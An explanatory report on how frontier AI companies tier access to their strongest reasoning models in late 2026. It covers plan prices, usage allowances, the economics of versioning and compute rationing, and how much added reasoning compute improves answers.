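# Do Paid Tiers of Frontier AI Decide Who Gets Expert Reasoning?

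## What do free, paying and approved users of frontier AI get?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models that exist at a given time. Most people use such models through an assistant, a website or app where they type a request and read the reply, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. All three companies offer their assistants in tiers, which are plans that differ in price, choice of models and usage allowance. The allowance is how much someone can use the models before the company slows them down, moves them to a weaker model or charges extra. The lowest tier is free. In late 2026 the most expensive plan for an individual costs about $200 a month at Anthropic and Google and $500 at OpenAI. Businesses and programmers can instead pay for exactly what they use, and the companies keep some models for organisations and people they have approved.

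### Tokens, reasoning and expert answers

Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. The API price is what developers and businesses pay per million tokens to use a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software call the model. The rate is lower for tokens the model reads than for tokens it writes.

A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Given a lease and an eviction notice, it might list the dates, find the clause on notice periods, and work out that the notice came a week too late. These steps also consist of tokens, and the company's computers have to produce every one, including those the user never sees. Inference compute is the computing a model uses each time it answers, not the computing used to train it. Longer reasoning takes more of it, so a slow reply costs the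 company more than a quick one from the same model.

Expert reasoning here means a correct multi-step answer to a problem that would otherwise need a trained professional. A fluent four-page memo on an eviction notice fails if it overlooks that the notice was delivered late. A correct answer to something anyone could look up doesn't count either, because it doesn't require a professional. A plan provides access to a model, but whether that access leads to a correct answer depends on the problem and the person asking. People can miss out because they can't afford the model, don't have permission to use it, or lack the skill or habit of using it well.

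### Plans and prices in late 2026

The table gives monthly US list prices before tax. The Go and Plus prices come from OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go*. Lindy's *ChatGPT pricing*, a software vendor's guide, still listed the same prices after the $500 plan launched on 29 September 2026. The Pro prices come from OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, and the models for each plan come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

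The Claude models and allowances come from Anthropic's published plan comparison. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* lists the price of Pro, and its *What is the Max plan?* lists the price of Max. Ultra's price comes from EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). The best record of Team and Enterprise seat prices is ChangeRadar's *Claude · Anthropic*, which has a copy of Anthropic's pricing page from 22 August. AI Toolbox's *Claude Pricing*, a vendor's guide from after the plans were renamed in October, gives the same seat prices.

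Google describes its full range of plans in *Get more out of Gemini*. The evidence is thinner for the fourth provider, the search assistant Perplexity. It comes from *Which AI assistant?* by Vonk (2026), a Dutch blogger who checked Perplexity's prices on 6 September.

From weakest to strongest, OpenAI's models are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra; Anthropic's are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable; and Google's are Hydrogen, Neon and Carbon.

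| Plan | Monthly price | Strongest model in the chat app | Use included | Price as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free | $0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Unlimited text chats; limits on files, images and tools | Nov 2026 |
| ChatGPT Go | $8 | GPT-5.6 Luna | As Free, with higher limits on files, images and data analysis | Autumn 2026 |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Limited use of the higher thinking levels | Autumn 2026 |
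| ChatGPT Pro 100 | $100 | GPT-6 Pro (Astra) | Weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro | Nov 2026 |
| ChatGPT Pro 200 | $200 | GPT-6 Pro (Astra) | More than Pro 100 | Nov 2026 |
| ChatGPT Pro 500 | $500 | GPT-6 Pro (Astra) | Most of the three; Ultrafast mode | Nov 2026 |
| ChatGPT Business | $25 a user, or $20 with annual payment | GPT-6 Pro (Astra) | Depends on type of seat | Autumn 2026 |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Negotiated | GPT-6 Pro, if the employer allows it | Depends on contract | Autumn 2026 |
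| Claude Free | $0 | Sonnet | Limited; amount unpublished | Aug 2026 |
| Claude Pro | $20, or $200 a year | Opus; Fable at extra cost | Base allowance | May 2026 |
| Claude Max | $100 | Fable | 5 times Pro | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Ultra | $200 | Fable | 10 times Pro's weekly limit | Oct 2026 |
| Claude Team | $25 or $125 a seat | Opus on standard seats, Fable on premium | Depends on type of seat | Aug 2026 |
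| Claude Enterprise | $20 a seat plus usage at API prices | Fable | Metered | Aug 2026 |
| Gemini Free | $0 | Google's software chooses | Base allowance | Dec 2026 |
| Google AI Plus | $4.99 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2 times Free | Dec 2026 |
| Google AI Pro | $19.99 | Gemini 4 Neon | 4 times Free | Dec 2026 |
| Google AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 5 or 20 times Google AI Pro | Dec 2026 |
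| Perplexity Free | $0 | No choice of model | 3 advanced searches a day, 1 long research report a month | Sept 2026 |
| Perplexity Pro | $17 with annual payment | User chooses | Adds research and file uploads | Sept 2026 |
| Perplexity Max | $167 with annual payment | User chooses | Heaviest individual plan | Sept 2026 |

Vonk found that Grok, the assistant built into the social network X, also gave higher limits to users paying $8 or $40 a month. Vonk found no published price for Grok's top plan.

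### Which model answers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all include their strongest general model in the ordinary chat app on individual plans that cost about $100 a month. Individual plans at around $20 include the next model down. In September, Vonk put the price of moving up to the "heavy model" at around twenty euros, which is still correct if that means Sol, Opus or Neon.

ChatGPT's $8 Go plan uses the same model as the free plan. Go subscribers get more uploads, images and data analysis, but OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* rules out Sol for them. Both groups use Luna, which Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) identifies as the smallest model in the GPT-5.6 family. (OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced a newer GPT-6 Luna for both groups on 7 October, but OpenAI's help page still listed GPT-5.6 Luna for them in December.) Subscribers to Plus and higher plans also get new models first.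 Levytam's *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (2026) reports that a chat version of GPT-6.2 Sol arrived in late November. It went to these plans, and Schock's *GPT-6.2 in ChatGPT* (2026) found no date for Free and Go.

It is harder to say how much a user loses by staying on Luna. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports an internal test on financial, medical and legal prompts that called for factual detail. Answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna than with an older model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. So where the older model gave 100 faulty answers, Luna would give about 38 and Sol about 32, which is a modest gap between a free plan and a $20 one. But OpenAI didn't give the older model's error rate, and getting the facts right is an easier test than getting a chain of reasoning right. The newest model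 may add little on such questions, since Schock reports from OpenAI's documentation that GPT-6.2 made errors about as often as GPT-6 Sol on difficult medical, legal and financial ones.

Anthropic divides access differently. Free users can't select Fable. Pro subscribers can, but they pay for it with usage credits on top of the $20 subscription. Max and Ultra subscribers can spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable, which uses up that allowance faster than other Claude models do. These are the rules in Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* as of December 2026; they were different earlier in the year.

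A Pro subscriber who buys no credits works with Opus 5.5, and how it compares with Fable 5.2 depends heavily on the task. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores for both models. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, Fable 5.2 matched or beat a human professional's work 41.3% of the time, and Opus did so 21.3% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions, Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% and Opus scored 67.7%. Opus did slightly better on one of the two scores for a test of office work. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus for most everyday work.

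The model a user gets depends on both their plan and the app or mode they use. ChatGPT has separate modes for long tasks (Work) and programming (Codex), and a $20 Plus subscriber can use GPT-6 Astra in either, though OpenAI leaves it out of the chat window on individual plans below $100. Free users get GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex but the weaker Luna in chat. Google AI Pro subscribers can use Carbon in Google Search but only Neon in the Gemini app. Someone who uses only the chat window can therefore get a weaker model than another person who pays the same price.

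Access at work can also depend on whoever manages the workspace. At launch, Astra was off in eligible ChatGPT Enterprise workspaces until the owner turned it on, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*. Anthropic gives administrators similar control over Fable. For safety reasons, Anthropic may also send biology or cybersecurity questions from a Fable subscriber on any plan to an older Opus model, unless it has approved that user for fuller access.

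### How much use a plan includes

In June 2026, the clearest difference between free and paid ChatGPT was the number of messages. Michigan Public's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) reported ten messages every five hours on the default model for free users, and up to 1,280 a day for Plus. In August, OpenAI lifted the limit on free text chats and moved free users to Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* summarized the change as "more chats but a weaker model". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* lists separate limits on files, images, voice and data analysis, so a free user who uploads a stack of bank statements to ask about them can still reach a limit.

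Paid ChatGPT plans also accept longer documents. In June, OpenAI's *Pricing* estimated that a free user could give ChatGPT about 12 pages of text at once. Vonk found the same free limit in September, compared with 40 pages on paid plans and 250 on the most expensive one. A long lease or medical history can easily exceed 12 pages. The limit Anthropic lists for Claude varies by model, up to a million tokens, but is the same on every plan.

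Anthropic and Google publish their usage allowances as multiples of a base amount, but neither tells buyers how many tokens the base holds. Claude subscribers get five times the use for five times the price on Max, and ten times the weekly use for ten times the price on Ultra. Google's $199.99 plan has twenty times the allowance of its $19.99 plan for ten times the price, which gives its heaviest users a discount.

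These labels can mislead. Until October, Anthropic called its Ultra plan "Max 20x". Anthropic now lists Ultra at ten times Pro's weekly limit, and EconoTimes reported that the renaming didn't change weekly allowances, so "Max 20x" subscribers presumably also got ten times Pro's weekly limit.

Allowances depend more on computing used than on the number of messages. Google counts the complexity of the prompt, the features in use and the length of the chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* estimates that five hours of work in Work or Codex on a standard Business seat covers 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra, or 250 to 2,000 to GPT-5.6 Luna. A message to Astra, the strongest model, therefore uses up the allowance roughly 45 to 50 times as fast as a message to Luna.

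The same page lists the cheapest way to use the top model in ordinary chat, a standard Business seat with 15 messages a month to OpenAI's Pro models. A premium seat includes 50 a week, about fourteen times as many. Lindy notes that Business has a two-seat minimum, so standard seats cost at least $50 a month, or $40 a month if paid annually. The $200 individual plan also has a weekly limit on GPT-6 Pro, the strongest model, after which ChatGPT switches to GPT-5.6 at a medium thinking level.

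### Thinking time and speed

OpenAI sells depth of reasoning as a separate setting. Plus subscribers can choose between an instant reply and two thinking levels, Medium and High. Pro plans add Extra High and GPT-6 Pro, which since October can run several agents in parallel on different parts of a problem. Free and Go users have fewer settings and a small reasoning model, Luna, which they can give more time by pressing a Think button.

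Anthropic's comparison of Claude plans has no row for thinking levels. Claude users who want longer reasoning mostly get it by using up more of their allowance, because the extra tokens count towards the limit. Gemini's limits depend on the complexity of the prompt, which has much the same effect.

Higher tiers also add speed, and OpenAI charges most for it. Its Ultrafast mode runs GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on a faster service in Work and Codex. Among the Pro plans, only the $500 one includes Ultrafast, and subscribers at $100 or $200 can't unlock it by buying credits. Fast mode uses the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate and Ultrafast at eight times, so an allowance that covers 40 tasks at standard speed would cover 16 in Fast mode and 5 in Ultrafast. Once the allowance runs out, Ultrafast draws on purchased credits at six times the standard credit rate. OpenAI says these multiples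 describe how fast the allowance is used and don't guarantee a faster result.

Claude subscribers on Max and Ultra get priority over Free and Pro users when traffic is heavy. A few minutes' wait hardly matters to someone with a single question about a lease, but it matters more to someone who runs long jobs all day and has to check each result before starting the next.

### What one large job costs

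API prices make it possible to cost a piece of work without knowing what a subscription's allowance holds. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2. Take a job in which the model reads 1 million tokens and writes 200,000. The input is about 750,000 words, or 1,500 densely typed pages, which would make a large case file. The output is about 150,000 words, most of it likely to be reasoning and drafts that nobody reads, since reasoning tokens count as output. The bill is

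1 × $8 + 0.2 × $40 = $8 + $8 = **$16**.

Output makes up a sixth of the tokens but half of the cost. Its share of the cost is larger when the question is short. For example, 2,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens cost about 42 cents, of which the input accounts for less than two.

The $16 price depends on caching, speed and the choice of model. A model often rereads the same material during a long job, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text kept in a cache, a temporary store. If 800,000 of the million input tokens came from the cache, the input would cost $1.76 and the whole job $9.76, excluding any charge for adding the text to the cache. Fast mode, which runs at up to 2.5 times the speed, doubles both the input and output rates, raising the original $16 to $32. The same job would have cost $20 on the previous model, Fable 5.1.

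A $16 job costs 80% of the $20 monthly price of Claude Pro. If usage credits cost the same as API tokens, a Pro subscriber who ran five such jobs in a month would pay $100 in total, the price of Max. Max also includes $100 a month in API credits for subscribers who claim them, enough for six of these jobs without using the plan's own allowance. Anyone who needs Fable every week is better off with Max, if they can afford $100 a month. Someone with one hard problem a year would pay $36 for a single month of Pro and $16 in credits. The same work costs $16 through the API without a subscription, but the buyer has to know how to set it up.

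## Why do AI companies sell reasoning in tiers?

AI companies sell reasoning in tiers for two main reasons. Tiers get people who are willing to pay more to do so, and they ration computing when a company doesn't have enough to give everyone its strongest model. The price list can look the same in either case, but the reason matters to someone on a free or $20 plan. Extra chips would help that person if the company is short of computing, but might not help at all if the company is protecting a higher price by limiting access.

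### Sorting buyers by what they will pay

Economists call it versioning when a company sells several qualities of one product so that buyers sort themselves by willingness to pay. A company can't see what an answer is worth to each customer, and a lawyer who would pay $200 has no reason to say so if $20 buys the same thing. The company therefore makes the $20 version worse so that the lawyer will choose the $200 one.

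Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen worked out how much worse in *Monopoly and Product Quality* (1978). In their model, a buyer of type θ gets a benefit of θ × q from a product of quality q, and quality costs money to produce. An efficient seller would keep raising each buyer's quality until the last improvement cost as much as it was worth to that buyer. That point is θ = C′(q), where C′(q) is the cost of slightly more quality. A monopolist who knows only how common each type is would instead set

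θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ) = C′(q).

f(θ) measures how many buyers are of type θ, and 1 − F(θ) is the share of buyers with higher types. Improving the version for type θ lets the seller charge those buyers more, but it also gives higher types a better cheap option, so the seller has to cut its higher prices to stop them from switching. The subtracted fraction is the cost of those price cuts. It is zero for the keenest buyers because nobody is above them, so they get the efficient quality. Every other type gets less than its efficient quality, and any type for which the left side is zero or negative gets nothing.

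In this model, lower quality costs less to produce. *Damaged Goods* (1996), by Raymond Deneckere and Preston McAfee, describes cases where the seller does extra work to make its product worse. IBM, for example, made a version of its laser printer pause so that it printed five pages a minute instead of ten, and sold it for less. The paper shows that such damage can still leave the seller and every buyer at least as well off, because the slower printer sells to people who would otherwise not have bought one.

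Smaller language models mostly aren't damaged goods in this sense. A message to Luna uses only a small fraction of the allowance that a message to Astra uses, so a company saves a lot of computing by moving someone to the smaller model.

### When tiers include people and when they demote them

Suppose a company has ten professional customers and ninety ordinary ones. Each professional would pay up to $200 a month for the full model and $30 for a light one. Each ordinary user would pay up to $25 for the full model and $15 for the light one. Serving a customer costs the company $10 with the full model and $1 with the light one.

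If the company sells only the full model, it can charge $25 and sell to all hundred, for a profit of 100 × $15 = $1,500. Or it can charge $200 and sell only to the professionals, for a profit of 10 × $190 = $1,900. The second option is more profitable, so the company charges $200 and the other ninety get nothing.

Now the company adds the light model at $15. It can no longer charge $200 for the full one, because a professional who switched to the light model would get $30 of value for $15 and come out $15 ahead. The full model has to be as good a deal, so its price can't exceed $185. The profit is

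90 × ($15 − $1) + 10 × ($185 − $10) = $1,260 + $1,750 = **$3,010**.

The menu serves everyone and leaves nobody worse off than before. But that changes if the professionals value the full model at only $120. A company selling only the full model would earn $1,100 by charging $120 and $1,500 by charging $25, so it would charge $25 and everyone would get the full model. It earns more by offering the light model at $15 and the full model at $105, which brings in $1,260 + $950 = $2,210. The professionals then pay $105 instead of $25 for the full model, and the other ninety customers move down to the light model.

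The effect of tiers therefore depends on what the company would have done without them. In this example, a company selling only one version switches from serving everyone to serving only professionals when the professionals' value passes $160. At that price, ten sales earn $1,500 in profit, the same as selling to everyone. Above $160, tiers give the other ninety customers access they would not otherwise have. Between $49 and $160, tiers move those customers from the full model to a lesser version. Below $49, the company earns more by selling everyone the full model at $25.

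Hal Varian proved in *Price Discrimination and Social Welfare* (1985) that charging different groups different prices for the same product can raise total welfare only if total sales rise. The example is consistent with this result, although it involves two products. When professionals value the full model at $200, the menu raises the number of customers from 10 to 100, and the total benefit after serving costs rises from $1,900 to $3,160. When they value it at $120, the number of customers stays at 100 and the total benefit falls from $2,450 to $2,360.

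This accounting measures worth by willingness to pay, which depends on income as well as need. It shows no loss to the ninety when they move to the light model, because whenever they buy, they pay exactly what their version is worth to them. But a tenant with an eviction notice may badly need the right answer and still have only $25 to spend on it.

The company also has little reason to improve the light model, even when doing so is free. Suppose an improvement raises the light model's value to $20 for ordinary users and $100 for professionals, who value the full model at $200. The company can charge $20 for the light model, but professionals would then get $80 of value beyond the price by choosing it, so the company has to cut the full model's price to $120 to keep them. Profit drops from $3,010 to $2,810.

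The example also doesn't explain free plans. If the company gave the light model away, it could charge at most $170 for the full one, and its profit would halve to $1,510. The company would need another reason to offer a free plan, such as advertising or the hope that free users will later subscribe.

### Selling a budget of tokens

*The Economics of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025) applies this theory to a monopolist that sells tokens. In its main example, buyers differ in how much they value accuracy on each task (w) and in the share of possible tasks they need done (s), both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each extra token improves an answer by less than the one before.

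A seller usually can't control which tasks a customer spends tokens on, so it sells a budget and lets the customer divide it up. Bergemann and colleagues proved that, under a standard assumption about diminishing returns, one number is then enough to describe each buyer. In the example it is

θ = w × √s.

Someone with w = 1 who needs help with a quarter of the tasks has θ = 0.5, and so does someone with w = 0.5 who needs help with all of them. Both would choose the same plan. The seller's problem is then the one Mussa and Rosen solved, with the token budget determining quality.

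If w and s are evenly spread, the most profitable menu offers nothing to buyers with θ below 1/3, who make up five ninths of the total. An efficient seller would give at least a few tokens to every buyer with a task of any value. The even spread is assumed for convenience, so five ninths isn't an estimate of how many people AI companies turn away. But the cutoff disadvantages people with rare, important problems. A tenant who needs expert help with one task in a hundred, and values it as highly as anyone, has w = 1 and s = 0.01, so θ is only 0.1 and the menu offers them nothing. If the company could set terms for each task, it would serve anyone with w above 1/2, including the tenant. Having to sell budgets instead reduces its profit by about 10%.

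The company can offer this menu by charging each buyer a fixed fee plus a price per token. That price is 2θ / (3θ − 1) times the token's cost to the company. A buyer with θ = 0.5 pays twice the cost per token, and the heaviest buyer, with θ = 1, pays the cost itself. Bergemann and colleagues write in their abstract that more intensive users face higher markups, but by their formula the markup per token falls as θ rises, while the fixed fee increases. The heaviest buyer's fee is about eight and a half times that of the buyer with θ = 0.5.

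In a later version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (2025, revised March 2026), buyers instead commit to a total spend and divide it among types of token that the company prices at cost. Smolin compared the theory with real plans in the Toulouse School of Economics interview *How should AI be priced?* (2026). At the time, Anthropic gave all paying subscribers the same family of models and varied how much they could use. OpenAI varied usage too, but also kept its most advanced reasoning for its $200 plan. Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach by leaving Fable out of the $20 plan's allowance.

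Smolin also considered competition from open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. People with little to spend would switch to these models and those who pay the most would stay, so the company's best response is to cut mid-tier prices. This competition could matter more to someone choosing between a $20 plan and a $100 plan than anything the company does on its own.

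Companies can also influence how much reasoning people use through default settings. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a company that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, which each user can keep, change or reject by leaving. In this model, the default affects how much reasoning users get only if they value the convenience of not changing it. Otherwise, they all end up with the amount that suits them best. The paper's experiments used two small models on maths and science questions, so they don't show how many real subscribers keep the default.

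### Rationing scarce computing

Sorting customers into tiers would be profitable even if chips were unlimited, but chips are scarce. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $44 billion on 1 May 2026, up from $9 billion earlier in the year. Data centres take much longer than four months to build. When every chip is busy, a long chain of reasoning for one customer displaces work for another, so the company has to decide whose work goes first.

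An AI company can reduce the load on its chips by raising prices, capping use, making people wait or sending them to a smaller model. Anthropic used to cap all subscribers' use over each five-hour period, which spread heavy use across the day. In October, EconoTimes reported that Anthropic had dropped this cap for verified Ultra accounts. OpenAI has offered API customers a discount on batches of work that can wait. A discount for waiting helps fill idle chips, but it also separates patient buyers from impatient ones.

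Scarcity also changes what would happen without tiers. Suppose the company in the earlier example, where professionals value the full model at $120, has only enough chips to serve that model to 19 of the hundred customers. If it sells nothing else, its best choice is to charge $120 and serve the ten professionals. If the light model needs a tenth of the computing, the same chips can serve ten people with the full model and ninety with the light one. With plentiful chips, tiers would move those ninety from the full model to the light one, but here tiers give them access they would otherwise lack.

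Asking whether a restriction saves computing helps separate the two causes. Smaller models and shorter thinking times both save it. OpenAI's decision to keep Ultrafast off its cheaper Pro plans is harder to justify this way, because it could charge those subscribers credits for the extra use. The rule looks like a way to sell the $500 plan, unless OpenAI has too little capacity to offer the fast service more widely.

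How a company responds when demand or competition changes also helps explain why it sells reasoning in tiers. The launch of Claude Fable 5 in summer 2026 is the best recorded case.

### How Fable moved in and out of subscriptions

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June at twice the API price of Opus 4.8, and it counted double towards subscribers' usage. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic planned to include it in paid subscriptions until 22 June, then charge usage credits for it until the company had enough capacity to make it a regular part of subscriptions again.

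Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the model. The controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company shut off access for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Neither a higher price nor more chips would have restored access, because the restriction was legal.

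The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day. Subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, this time only until 7 July. That day, Android Authority (2026) reported that an Anthropic engineer had said Fable would return to standard plans when "capacity allows".

Meanwhile OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* described as similar in performance at a third of the cost. The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic postponed Fable's removal twice within a week, the second time to 19 July. On 12 July Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, noted that OpenAI was loosening its limits just as Anthropic struggled with its own. OpenAI had temporarily removed the five-hour limit on Plus, Business and Pro, and was making Sol more efficient so that each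 task would use less of the allowance.

Anthropic then changed its plan and, from 20 July, made Fable 5 a standard part of Max and premium Team seats, for up to half of the weekly limit. Pro subscribers and standard Team users got a one-time $100 credit and had to pay API prices after that. A temporary 50% increase in weekly limits ended at the same time. If a normal week's allowance is 100 units, a Max subscriber could use 75 on Fable 5 during the increase and 50 afterwards.

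According to Android Authority's *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* (2026), Anthropic said that demand had been unexpectedly high and hard to predict, so it had expanded access as computing became available. The Decoder said the change of plan was probably a response to OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, agreed, and asked why anyone would pay $100 or $200 a month for a plan without Anthropic's best model. Willison also wondered whether the company would have to move chips from training new models to serving Fable. If it could do that, Anthropic was partly choosing how much capacity subscribers got.

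A shortage of computing explains the short trial periods and the cap of half the weekly limit fairly well, but it explains the line Anthropic drew between Pro and Max less well. If Fable uses up an allowance faster because it needs more computing, a Pro subscriber who spent the whole allowance on Fable would need no more chips than one who spent it on Opus. Excluding Pro would then save computing only if Fable led people to use more of their allowance. The exclusion also gives Pro subscribers a strong reason to pay $100 for Max. Anthropic has since cut Fable's API price by a fifth without adding the model to Pro's allowance. Rationing probably decided the timing in June and July, but sorting probably has more to do with where the line is now.

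### Who pays for the heaviest subscribers?

A flat fee can buy a very large amount of computing. SemiAnalysis bought every subscription that OpenAI and Anthropic offered, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*. TechSpot reports that the firm then ran long coding and agent tasks until it reached the weekly limits, and priced the use at API rates. The $200 ChatGPT plan allowed up to about $14,000 of use a month, and the $200 Claude plan, now called Ultra, about $8,000. Press coverage of the estimate dates from June, before GPT-6 and OpenAI's $500 plan.

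These are the prices a developer would pay, and the companies' own costs are lower. Fireside Alpha (2026), a newsletter, put the break-even point for the two plans at 5.7% to 10% of maximum use. Those figures fit a computing cost of about a quarter of the API price, since a quarter of $8,000 is $2,000 and the $200 fee covers 10% of that. The newsletter also put Anthropic's gross margin on its API business at 85% or more. At that margin, a fully used Claude plan would cost Anthropic $1,200 or less, and the break-even point would be about 17% or higher.

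Ten subscribers to the $200 Claude plan together pay $2,000. If computing costs a quarter of the API price and one of them uses the whole allowance, that person costs the company $2,000, leaving nothing to serve the other nine. The plan makes money only if most subscribers stay far below their limits, so light users pay for heavy users on the same plan.

Ordinary enthusiasts can also cost more than they pay. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison, a programmer, calculated the API price of 30 days of what he describes as moderately heavy use on two $100 plans, one from each company. The total was $1,199.79 for Claude and $980.37 for OpenAI's Codex. If Anthropic's own costs were a quarter of its API prices, the Claude use would have cost the company about $300.

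Businesses probably cover some of the difference, because enterprise customers now pay API prices. According to Fireside Alpha, more than 80% of Anthropic's annualised revenue came from the API side. But none of these figures show how many subscribers come near their limits, so it isn't clear whether the $200 plans lose money overall.

The margins also weaken Smolin's conclusion that companies are putting growth ahead of short-term profit. Smolin infers this from the API's flat price per token, because a seller that wanted to maximise total value would charge the same for every token. But such a seller would charge only what each token costs to serve, and an 85% margin means Anthropic charges nearly seven times its cost.

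The discount is largest for subscribers who can use a model heavily all month. Someone who used the full $8,000 of API-priced work on the Claude plan would pay 2.5 cents per dollar of that work, and someone who used 5% of it would pay 50 cents. A tenant who buys a single Fable answer through the API pays full price.

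## How much better is an answer that uses more computing?

Extra computing improves an answer most when the work is long and someone can check the result. It adds little to routine advice. For tasks between these two, a small increase in reasoning can provide most of the gain. *GPT-6 Astra*, by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, compares Astra's five levels of reasoning effort on the Intelligence Index, a set of professional, programming and science tests. The highest level used about five times as many output tokens as the lowest and raised the score from 43 to 57. Moving up one level, from low to medium, produced nearly two thirds of that gain.

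### Ways to spend more computing

The simplest way to use more computing on an answer is to let the model reason for longer. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task running its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. The paper treats test scores as rising with the logarithm of the computing used to answer, until they get close to the maximum. Under that rule, going from 10,000 tokens to 20,000 helps about as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000.

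A model can also attempt the same problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a model that solves a problem 20% of the time, ten attempts give 1 − 0.8^10, or about **89%**.

This is the chance that at least one of the ten answers is correct. Someone still has to identify a correct one, and picking at random gives the same 20% chance as a single attempt. Programmers can often find the right answer by running each version of the code against tests, and a computer can check a formal proof. An unreliable checker limits the gain. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also one in ten wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 20% chance of producing a correct answer that passes and an 8% chance of producing a wrong one that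 passes. So 0.20 / 0.28, or 71%, of the answers that pass are correct, however many attempts the user makes. A user who makes up to ten attempts and takes the first answer that passes gets a correct one 69% of the time.

Attempts by the same model aren't fully independent either. If a model has no information about a change to a city's eviction rules, it will probably miss the change in every attempt.

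Without a checker, software can take a vote among the model's attempts and return the most common answer. On a question with two possible answers, if the model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 attempts will be right about 75% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 25% of the time. Voting favours the answer the model gives most often, so it lowers accuracy when that answer is a common misconception. Agreement between attempts can also make the wrong answer look more trustworthy.

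A refinement system uses feedback from each attempt to improve the next. This suits ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles, because each puzzle comes with worked examples that a program can use to test a proposed rule. In a 2025 analysis copied on Longterm Wiki, a refinement system that Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 a task. The best commercial model working alone, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a task. The two results came from different models, so refinement may not explain the whole difference. Opus 4.5 also gained from parallel computing. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that when the model used this method, it outscored everyone who had taken Anthropic's two-hour engineering exam for job candidates.

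A team of agents divides a job instead of repeating it. A lead model plans the work, hands out pieces and combines the results. Anthropic reports that in its own testing Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than a thousand subagents. The company suggests using the small Haiku 5.5 for well-defined pieces. If each of a thousand subagents reads 20,000 tokens and writes 5,000, the work costs $360 at Fable's prices and $4.50 at the Haiku prices given in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*. This approach suits work such as finding the same clause in a thousand contracts. A single chain of argument is harder to divide because each step depends on the one before.

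### Where longer reasoning stops helping

Astra's gains shrink faster than the logarithmic rule predicts. From low to medium effort, output tokens rose by about three quarters and the score rose by 9 points. From medium to maximum effort, output tokens tripled but the score rose by only 5 points. The average task took 3 minutes at low effort, 7 at medium and 19 at maximum.

Anthropic's models show the same pattern. The table gives Intelligence Index scores and API costs per task from Artificial Analysis's *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*. The models were released in September and July 2026.

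| Reasoning effort | Opus 5 score | Opus 5 cost | Fable 5.1 score | Fable 5.1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 39 | $1.10 | 47 | $2.37 |
| Medium | 45 | $2.19 | 49 | $2.98 |
| High | 48 | $3.61 | 51 | $3.91 |
| Extra high | 50 | $4.88 | 53 | $5.98 |
| Maximum | 51 | $5.86 | 53 | $7.63 |

Raising Fable from extra high to maximum effort cost $1.65 more a task and added no points. The index has changed several times in 2026, so scores from different versions aren't comparable, but each version provides another test of the same increase in effort. At Fable 5.1's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the increase added one point for $1.04 a task. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, which uses a newer version of the index, it lowered the score from 50 to 49. The average gain over the three versions is zero.

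ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, found much the same. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original puzzles at both high and maximum effort. On ARC-AGI-2, maximum effort raised the score from 88.3% to 90.4%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes this levelling-off in scores as typical when models think for longer.

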